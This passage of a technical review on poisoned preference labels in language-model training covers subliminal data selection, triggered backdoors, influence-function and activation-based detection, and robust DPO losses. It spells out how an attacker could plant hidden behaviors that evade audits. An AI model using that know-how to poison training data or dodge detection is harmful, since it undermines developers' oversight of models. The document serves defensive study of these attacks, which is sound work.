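Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, demonstrate this with ordinary preference datasets. They describe the behavior they want as a system prompt s, an instruction that a model reads before the conversation. For each pair, with y as the preferred answer and z as the rejected one, they calculate

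[log π(y|x, s) − log π(z|x, s)] − [log π(y|x) − log π(z|x)]

A preference pair gets a positive score if an instruction makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs, leave the labels unchanged and train a model on them without the instruction. The model then behaves to some extent as if it had received the instruction. In different experiments, models answered in Spanish after training on data that contained no Spanish, favored a particular animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The pairs had similar effects on models from different families than the model used to select them.

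As in the earlier explanation for label flips, many small pushes add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that the log-probability of an answer is roughly the dot product of two lists of about 10,000 numbers, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and answer. Most pairs are unrelated to the target behavior, but nearly all still push slightly toward or away from it.

Suppose each preference pair pushes the model toward or away from the attacker's target, and these pushes average 0 across 100,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. The pushes from 10,000 random pairs would largely cancel, leaving a total of around 100 in either direction. The 10,000 pairs with the strongest pushes toward the target would average about 1.75 each and add up to 17,500. No single pair in this group would stand out, since one pair in ten belongs to it.

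Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, conclude that inspecting examples one at a time can mislead and that an audit has to consider their combined effect. They add that the researchers had removed examples directly related to the target behavior.

The attacker here controls the entire selection, as someone who publishes a shortened or "cleaned" version of a public dataset would, so this is not an attack at a low poisoning rate. An annotator who supplies 0.5% of the labels does not have that control.

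Labels can carry a hidden preference even when neither answer is better. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, judged them. The labels favored the lists that this instruction made more likely. After DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, the neutral model scored 5.5 points higher than a control model on choosing cats. When every label was reversed, it scored 7.9 points lower than the control.

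No annotator could call any of these labels wrong, so none can be identified as poisoned on its own. But the biased judge chose every label in the dataset, and the effects were still modest, especially for pandas. The main experiments also required access to the judge's internal probabilities, which a human annotator could not imitate.

### Looking for the combined effect

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for hidden effects in a dataset as a whole by looking for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a model generated the data under a hidden instruction, then in theory no other instruction fits the data as well on average.

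The search is difficult because there are so many possible texts. SALVE therefore starts with a list of vectors that the model takes as input in place of a written instruction, and adjusts them until they fit the data. The model then proposes wordings for the vectors, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps those that best fit a sample of the data.

In tests on number lists written by a model with a hidden preference for an animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. A similar earlier method identified it in 7 attempts, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also reliably recovered the instruction when Hu and colleagues used the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to choose real preference pairs.

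In these successes, most of the data reflect the same effect. A backdoor in 0.5% of pairs would give SALVE a much weaker signal, because even an instruction that described it perfectly would improve the fit on only one pair in 200. Hu and colleagues also mixed the number lists with unrelated data and found that SALVE identified the animal whenever the mixture still changed the trained model's behavior. That is encouraging, but an animal preference is much simpler than a backdoor that depends on a trigger.

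Reading the data is less reliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used automated searches to produce 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. On a sample of 64 datasets that varied in how surprising their effects were, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%.

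A developer who examines a real dataset has a harder task because they have no short list of possible effects to choose from. Ye and colleagues also mention that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills accidentally made the model more dishonest. These examples all concern supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well people or AI judges would do with preference pairs.

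Draganov and colleagues planted attitudes that survived all 11 defenses they tested on the fine-tuning data. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed the attack, but were less effective when the behavior depended on a trigger.

### Do theorems about undetectable backdoors apply to labels?

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, but the attackers they study have far more power than an annotator. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps a way to change its decisions. The paper's two main constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

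One backdoor technique adds a check for a digital signature to a finished classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

The other construction changes only the random numbers that the company uses in training. Even a client with all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell whether there is a backdoor. This construction applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, not to language models.

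An attacker who flips labels controls neither the code nor the random numbers. The developer trains the model and has the evidence of the attack in the dataset. In the construction based on random numbers, the training data are clean, so checking the labels would find nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that poisoned labels are undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that backdoors planted through poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", because existing filters can find traces of them in a model's internal representations. This is too optimistic about preference data, since a filter of that kind failed in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests. One proposed remedy is that a client could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This doesn't help with labels either, because a developer who trains on flipped labels still runs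 that procedure correctly.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. They describe a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the function with any other from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs on at most a share ε of all inputs.
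4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, as the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If this dimension were a million, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

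Real defenders also have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes programs designed to conceal their workings.

That negative result doesn't apply to flipped labels. It assumes an attacker who can rewrite the function at will, while someone who flips 212 labels can only get models that ordinary training produces from those labels. The guarantees are hard to apply too, because the game's trigger is random, whereas a label attacker who can write prompts chooses one. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

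A simpler argument does apply to labels. If poisoned labels followed exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so would the models trained on them, and the planted behavior would be no more likely than without an attack. More generally, for any behavior that the attacker wants,

(its probability with the attack) − (its probability without) ≤ (best test's detection rate) − (that test's false alarm rate)

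If an attack raises the chance that training produces a certain backdoor from 1% to 91%, then some test of the data must have a detection rate at least 90 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. One such test is to train a model on the data and try the trigger.

The developer doesn't know the trigger and would have to search for it. Influence functions trace a behavior back to the training pairs behind it, so they also need a behavior to start from. Searching the labels avoids that problem but requires an estimate of how honest annotators would have labeled each slice of the data, which a dataset with one label per pair doesn't provide.

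## Can data attribution find the poisoned labels?

Data attribution can find some poisoned labels, but only if the developer already knows which behavior to look for. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, even an excellent detector would flag about eleven clean pairs for every poisoned one, and the detectors researchers have tried on flipped preference labels are much less accurate.

### What an influence function estimates

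The surest way to measure what one preference pair contributes to a model is to remove it, retrain and compare. For the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, that would take 42,537 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write the influence of training pair i on a reward model as

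−∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

- ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i. Giving the pair slightly more weight in training pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into the distance the parameters would move. If many other pairs hold a parameter in place, the loss curves sharply there and the parameter barely moves.
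- ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, a small collection of pairs whose labels the developer trusts. It converts the movement into a change in validation loss.

A positive influence means more weight on the pair would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels. The developer ranks the pairs by influence and inspects the highest. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is only roughly true of a large model, and that the change in the pair's weight is small.

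### A calculation with two parameters

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for caution and one for friendliness, and both are 0 after training. Every margin is then 0, so the gradient for a pair is −½ times the difference between the winner's features and the loser's.

The developer has one trusted pair, in which a blunt, cautious answer about a heater beats a friendly, relaxed one. The difference between the two answers is (1, −1), so the validation gradient is (−0.5, 0.5).

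In one training pair, a flipped label makes relaxed heater advice beat equally friendly cautious advice, with a difference of (−1, 0). In another, an honest annotator prefers a much friendlier answer about recipes, with a difference of (0, 2).

Few pairs in the dataset differ in caution, but most differ in friendliness. Suppose the Hessian is therefore 0.05 for caution and 0.25 for friendliness, with no interaction between the two. Its inverse multiplies the caution entry by 20 and the friendliness entry by 4.

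| | Flipped heater label | Honest recipe label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Movement of the weights | (−10, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Influence on validation loss | 5 | 2 |
| Influence without the Hessian | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Without the Hessian, the recipe label would look twice as harmful as the flipped label. The Hessian reverses the order because so few other pairs involve caution. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing the flipped pair should lower the validation loss by about 0.005.

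An honest annotator who liked the relaxed answer would have produced the same gradient and the same score of 5.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives a version of influence functions for DPO that leaves out the Hessian. A pair's score is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the margin the model gives that pair, so pairs the model has learned thoroughly get low scores, which could hide a well-learned backdoor. Using the cosine similarity of the gradients removes the 1 − σ(m) factor, because it compares only their directions.

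Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had already adapted influence functions to reward models and DPO. They built their validation pairs from the model's own answers before and after training, so a developer who notices an unwanted change doesn't need anyone to write examples of it. They traced changes in bias and truthfulness to pairs in HH-RLHF, but mainly checked whether the scores matched human intuition, which is weaker evidence than removing the pairs and retraining.

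### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues trained their reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and freezes the rest. That still left 42 million trainable parameters, so the Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

They therefore used an approximation named DataInf:

H⁻¹ ≈ average over training pairs of (λI + v vᵀ)⁻¹

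Here v is a pair's gradient, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. DataInf inverts each pair's contribution separately and then averages the results. Each inverse has a simple formula, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. This introduces an error, because the average of the inverses is not the inverse of the average. For the numbers 1 and 4, the average of the inverses is 0.625 and the inverse of the average is 0.4. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

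Storage is the next obstacle. One gradient takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs would need 16 TB. Min and colleagues shuffle the entries of each gradient, multiply them by random numbers and add them up in bins. This roughly preserves the dot products and leaves about 65,000 numbers, or 256 KB, per gradient, so 100,000 pairs take up about 26 GB.

Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. Because the compressed gradients are reusable, a developer could test many suspected behaviors in little more time than it takes to test one.

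EK-FAC approximates the Hessian by treating each layer separately and building its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹∇L by repeatedly improving an estimate of it, without writing out the Hessian.

Gradient tracing drops the Hessian and compares the training and validation gradients directly. In the two-parameter example, this ranked the honest recipe label ahead of the flipped one. Results on real models conflict. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found gradient similarity almost as effective as EK-FAC for harmful advice in fine-tuning data. But *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) found it no better than random selection at picking out harmful preference pairs.

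### Comparing activations instead

Another family of methods compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. The developer subtracts the activations for a good answer from those for an unwanted one, which gives a direction for the unwanted behavior. Computing the difference between the winner and loser of every preference pair then shows which pairs point in that direction. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) shows that simple methods of this kind approximate a form of influence function and give similar results more than ten times faster.

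Activations may be much better at finding a triggered backdoor. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted one in 5% of a set of instruction examples. Their method, RepT, combines the activations at the end of the prompt with the direction they would have to change in to produce the first word of the answer. The table gives the share of the 100 highest-ranked examples that were poisoned. Random selection would give about 5%.

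| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| DataInf | 5.0% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| TracIn (gradient tracing) | 6.5% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| LESS (gradient tracing) | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| RepT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

LESS failed because of the trigger, but gradient methods can find other kinds of planted examples. When the planted examples were plainly harmful and had no trigger, they made up 42% to 56% of LESS's top 100.

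RepT's near-perfect score may not carry over to preference labels. The method compares the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, which suits poisoned examples with a shared trigger and similar answer openings. In a label-flipping attack, the winning answers are ordinary texts that other people or models wrote, and they may have little in common.

### Flipped preference labels

Min and colleagues ran the most direct test on preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that longer answers won. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% in favor of flattering answers. They wanted to imitate biased annotators, but an attacker who flips labels in one direction would produce the same kind of data.

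They compared detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| | Toward longer answers | Toward flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | about 980 | about 630 |
| Validation pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC, influence function | 0.80 | 0.711 |
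| AUC, outlier methods | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Lead over GPT-4o in flips caught | 5.3 points | 14.8 points |
| Lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro in flips caught | 25.6 points | 11.9 points |

The last two rows compare the detectors at the same false alarm rate. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the gap might be smaller with a current model.

These results depend heavily on the validation sets, which Min and colleagues built for the bias they were looking for. The set for the length experiment contained only pairs whose preferred answer was short and helpful. A general validation set worked less well, and one from another dataset, HelpSteer2, reduced the AUC to 0.62. As few as 50 pairs were enough if they suited the bias being tested. A defender therefore needs few trusted labels, but it is hard to know which bias to test for.

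They also applied the method to the original labels, where any errors were honest ones. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked pairs to be mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 to be mislabeled. The method therefore works well for cleaning data, but honest mistakes that rank highly make poison harder to find. If 13% of the 42,537 harmlessness pairs also had wrong labels, about 5,500 honest mistakes could appear near the top of the ranking alongside an attacker's 212 flips.

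Removing honest errors also seems to bring little benefit. Using data with no planted poison, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ranked about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries by influence and retrained a reward model without the worst 10%. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. To save computing, they had removed the original posts from the data, which may have made wrong labels harder to recognize because a summary's accuracy can't be judged without the post.

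### Tracing a behavior that appeared after DPO

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, comes closer to a real investigation. Goodfire noticed that the open model OLMo 2 7B became easier to misuse during DPO. Before DPO, it refused to write false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the user also asked for no more than 50 words.

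Nobody planted this behavior, but the formatting instruction works much like a trigger. The source was somewhere in a set of 378,000 preference pairs. The answers came from 20 language models, and the labels came from GPT-4o's grades.

Goodfire collected 150 requests that showed the problem and averaged the difference in activations between the harmful answers and the refusals. It then ranked the preference pairs by how closely each pair's activation difference matched that average. The top-ranked pairs were mostly requests for explicit or insulting content in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and retraining with their labels swapped reduced them by 78%.

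The activation method beat both LESS and an AI judge when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but did worse than both at the smallest removal size. It cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Removing the 30,000 pairs, which were 8% of the dataset, still left more than a third of the behavior in place.

Defenders usually won't have 150 examples of the problem to start from. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) starts from the dataset instead and looks for behaviors it would teach, before anyone trains on it. The method passes about 260,000 preference pairs through a model and identifies the concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. This revealed problems that few people would have tested for, including false praise for nonsensical questions about physics.

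To test the method on deliberate poison, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. Using the method, Goodfire found the cause and largely removed the effect. A behavior that common is much easier to find than a backdoor in 0.5% of pairs. Goodfire could only partly fix some of the natural problems, including the praise for bad physics and a tendency to invent web links.

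### Starting from a single symptom

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trace deliberate poisoning in image classifiers from just one misclassified picture. They blur or rotate the picture, give it a random label and recalculate the influence of every training image. The influence of poisoned images tends to drop sharply, while that of clean images follows no clear pattern. The method flags the training images whose influence drops in nearly every altered version.

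The experiments covered three attacks on two datasets of 50,000 training images, with poisoning rates from 0.25% to 1%. Only 2% to 37% of the flagged images were actually poisoned. Retraining without the flagged images still cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for plain EK-FAC.

In one case the method flagged only about 97 of 500 poisoned images, along with roughly 2,800 clean ones. Removing all the flagged images brought the attack's success rate to 0%, while removing the other 403 poisoned images instead left it at 100%. A few of the poisoned images seem to have caused most of the attack's effect, although the comparison is not quite fair because only the first set included clean images.

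When Li, Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image, the method failed on one of the two datasets. So a developer who catches one false label can't rely on the method to find the others.

That work did not test preference pairs. A similar test might swap the two answers in an affected pair and reword the prompt, but changing a sentence without changing its meaning is harder than blurring a picture. Results for text are also weaker so far. In *f-INE* (2025), deliberately biased instructions made a model more negative about Joe Biden. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of those instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance.

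### Removing the right examples can still change little

An influence score estimates the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example. Adding up the scores of thousands of examples may not give the effect of removing them all. If 200 poisoned pairs produce a backdoor that always works and 100 would do the same, removing any one pair has no effect, so each could get a score near zero. Muhamed and colleagues' results on chosen sets of poisoned examples also show that the effect of a set can depend on which examples are combined.

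Paulo and colleagues saw this kind of redundancy in models fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of deliberately bad career advice. Such training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. With the full dataset, about 45% of test answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered that only to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was informative, but the remaining bad advice was enough to sustain the behavior.

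Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
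| Trained activation probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the simple activation method, but removing the examples it picked helped much less. The AI judge did best because risky advice is easy to recognize by reading it. A judge would not have that advantage with flipped labels that look like a matter of taste.

The same methods mostly failed on broad habits that a model shows after ordinary fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not reduce the model's use of the phrase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these habits earlier and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, attribution may work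 better on a planted trigger, which the model can't have learned before, than on an attack that strengthens an existing tendency to flatter.

Dataset size is less of an obstacle to data attribution than it was. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 instruction examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They dropped the Hessian, calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

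In models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, the method distinguished that code from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Removing the fifth of the full dataset that best matched a collection of unsafe answers and retraining the models lowered the success rate of a standard attack from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for OLMo. Filtering with an AI judge made almost no difference.

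That dataset contained no deliberate poison and no preference labels. The result is still encouraging because the removed examples looked harmless. But removing a fifth of the data is a crude fix, and it left most of the weakness in place.

### Without the trigger, the score is zero

Every method that traces a behavior back to training data needs an example of that behavior, and for a backdoor the example must contain the trigger. In the earlier heater example, the reward model could fit the poisoned pairs using only an extra preference for relaxed advice when HX-40 appears. Removing one of those pairs would then not change how the model scores ordinary heater questions, so the pair's influence on a validation set without HX-40 would be zero. Real networks don't separate the two cases so completely, but ordinary validation pairs will probably still give a very weak signal.

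A user can report the symptom, testers can find it by trying to break the model, or a method like Goodfire's can find it by searching for unexpected things the data might teach the model.

### Most flagged pairs would be clean

Suppose a developer does know the behavior and has a detector that catches 90% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 212 poisoned pairs and 42,325 clean ones. The detector would flag 191 poisoned pairs and 2,116 clean ones, so only 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

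That detector is also much better than the ones researchers have built for this task. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the flipped pairs at a false alarm rate of 5% requires an AUC of about 0.98. Min and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.80 for length, which would catch about 32% at the same false alarm rate.

Simple detectors can do far worse. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the reward models that guide image generators. Detectors based on reward scores had an AUC of up to 0.67, but at a 5% false alarm rate they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. The detectors did not use attribution, and the attacker had optimized the poison.

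| Share of poison caught, with 5% false alarms | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 191 | 2,116 | 8.3% |
| 32% | 69 | 2,116 | 3.2% |
| 8.6% | 18 | 2,116 | 0.9% |

Picking pairs at random would be right 0.5% of the time.

### When to remove everything the detector flags

A detector can be worth using even if 92% of the pairs it flags are clean. Removing all 2,307 flagged pairs discards 5.4% of the data and leaves 21 poisoned pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO experiments, even carefully selected poison had little effect at 0.1%. The image experiments also suggest that a detector doesn't have to find every poisoned example if it finds the ones that matter most. The weaker detector, which catches 32% of the poisoned pairs, would lower the rate only to 0.35%, which might not be enough.

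Swapping the flagged labels would be a mistake here because it would correct 191 labels and reverse 2,116 that were fine. Swapping worked for Goodfire because a large share of the pairs at the top of its ranking favored the behavior it wanted to remove.

Removal also does a less obvious kind of harm, because the 5% of the data flagged by mistake consists of the honest labels that most resemble the poison, not a random sample. In the earlier heater example, 150 of 200 honest labels favored caution, and an attacker flipped 50 of those, leaving 100 labels for each side. A detector aimed at relaxed heater advice cannot distinguish the 50 flipped labels from the 50 honest ones, so it flags all 100. Removing them leaves only the 100 labels for caution, and the model learns that everyone prefers the cautious answer.

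Relabeling only the flagged pairs would also distort the result. If honest annotators favor caution three to one, they would label about 75 of the 100 flagged pairs as cautious. The 100 unflagged pairs are all labeled cautious already, so the total would be 175 to 25, or seven to one. To restore the three-to-one ratio, the developer has to relabel all 200 heater pairs. Attribution is therefore more useful for identifying the affected subject than for deciding which labels to discard.

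Removing everything makes the most sense when the developer wants none of the behavior, as with instructions for violence, and has plenty of other data. It makes less sense for subjects on which honest people disagree and the model should reflect their disagreement.

### Pooling weak evidence by annotator

Even when scores are too noisy to judge a single pair, combining them across hundreds of pairs can reveal a lot about the annotator who labeled them. An annotator who labeled 4% of the data would have 1,701 pairs. If all those labels are honest, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate should flag about 85 of them, with a standard error of about 9. If the annotator supplied all 212 flipped labels, the detector that catches 90% of flips would flag about 265, which is 20 standard errors above the count expected from honest labels. The detector that catches 32% would flag about 143, or 6.5 standard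 errors above that count. The detector that catches 8.6% would exceed it by less than one standard error.

Dropping a dishonest annotator's work also discards fewer pairs than dropping the flagged pairs (1,701 instead of 2,307), and it removes all of the poison.

An honest annotator can also stand out, though. A detector aimed at length bias would flag many labels from someone who sincerely prefers long answers.

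Goodfire tried something similar with the 20 language models that had written the answers in its DPO data. It identified the four models whose winning answers appeared most often near the top of the ranking, and removed every pair that involved any of them. That reduced the harmful behavior by 84%, more than removing or swapping individual pairs did. But Goodfire tried four ways of ranking the models, each of which produced a different set of four, and 84% is the best result. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have removed about 37% of the pairs.

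Pooling by annotator also fails if 20 annotators share the 212 flips and each labels 1,000 pairs. Even the detector that catches 90% then finds an excess of only 1.3 standard errors per person, so the developer would have to pool the scores by phrase or by batch instead.

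## What protects a model when the poisoned labels cannot be found?

Randomly assigning pairs and limiting how many labels one person supplies probably protect a model better than any special training loss. These two rules stop an attacker from labeling enough pairs on one subject, so nobody has to identify the false labels. The argument for them rests mostly on arithmetic, because researchers have tested defenses in training far more than rules for collecting data.

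### Correcting for random errors

The corrected loss given earlier for uniform noise comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). The developer has to know ε, the chance that a label comes out reversed. In the heater example, honest annotators preferred the cautious answer in 75% of 200 pairs. If random errors reverse 16% of the labels, the recorded share falls to 67%. When training fits these pairs fully, the corrected loss gives the cautious answer a probability of

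(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

where s is the recorded share. With s = 0.67 and ε = 0.16, this is 0.75, so the model recovers the honest preference.

The correction needs more data. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, where ε is the error rate. That is 2.2 times as many at an error rate of 16%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

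They tested the method on movie reviews, with 10,000 training pairs and 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate classifier scored how positive the model's reviews were. The average score was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO, and 0.99 with DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. However, they had kept only pairs with a clear winner, so the data contained little of the honest disagreement that gives an attacker cover.

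Chosen flips break the assumption behind the correction. Suppose an attacker flips 100 of the cautious heater labels, which leaves a cautious share of 25%. The corrected loss treats this as a majority for the relaxed answer that random errors have partly hidden, and makes the model even more certain of it. A more conservative loss, (1 − ε)L + εL′, pulls every preference toward indifference instead. These are the margins that each loss would produce with ε at 0.16:

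| Loss | Honest labels (150 to 50) | After 100 chosen flips (50 to 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Conservative | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Corrected | 1.88 | −1.88 |

Each loss treats all 200 labels alike, so it can widen or narrow the margin but can't change which answer scores higher. The corrected loss also exaggerates honest preferences, because it treats sincere minority votes as errors.

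The exaggeration comes from a constant that the corrected loss adds to the strength of every DPO training step. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this constant is ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.24 when ε is 0.16. If the model still ranks a flipped pair against its label, with a margin of −2, the step has a strength of 1.12 instead of 0.88. Once the model has fully learned that pair, the strength falls to zero under ordinary DPO but stays at 0.24 under the corrected loss. The added strength helps on balance when errors are random, because most labels are right, but if an attacker has flipped most of the labels on one subject, it mainly reinforces the flipped labels there.

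### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

The two defenses from Yang and colleagues both score every pair by the length of βd, the vector that flipping the pair's label would add to the gradient. This score is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label, so the defenses don't depend on guessing which labels are false.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. The pair ranked r gets a weight of

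exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ)

where τ sets how gradual the change is. With the main experiment's K of 48,000 and τ of 20,000, the highest-scoring pair keeps 9% of its weight, and the pair ranked 48,000th keeps nearly all of it.

For any attack with at most K flips, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full, clean data by at most

(T + Kδ) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

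Here N is the number of pairs, T is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score left after trimming. The first term limits the harm from discarding useful pairs, and the second limits the harm from flips that remain after trimming.

Suppose 200 of 40,000 pairs have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and K is 200. The first term is 0.0125 and the second is 0.0025. Without a defense, 200 flips could shift the gradient by at most T/N, or 0.01. Trimming cuts the damage that flips could do from 0.01 to 0.0025, but it raises the total bound from 0.01 to 0.015. The total bound can never be lower than the bound for undefended DPO, because T/N is part of the first term. Trimming helps only if discarding the pairs does much less harm than the bound allows.

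Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using fixed features from a small language model. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence (lower is better) between each method's policy and the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt.

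| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with a penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

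The penalty grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The targeted attack used the greedy search from Yang and colleagues' earlier paper to push the model toward the opposite of what it would learn from clean labels.

The corrected loss was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes a loss that, in Yang and colleagues' version, gives less weight to pairs the model fits badly. It did almost as poorly against targeted flips, with a distance of 1.066. Once a model has learned the poison, it fits the honest labels that contradict the poison badly, so this loss gives them less weight.

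Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 was the same as when Yang and colleagues trimmed clean data, so all of it came from discarding good pairs. Against targeted flips, Trim-K alone was worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and about 25% of the remaining labels were false. The penalty lowered the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming then lowered it to 0.118.

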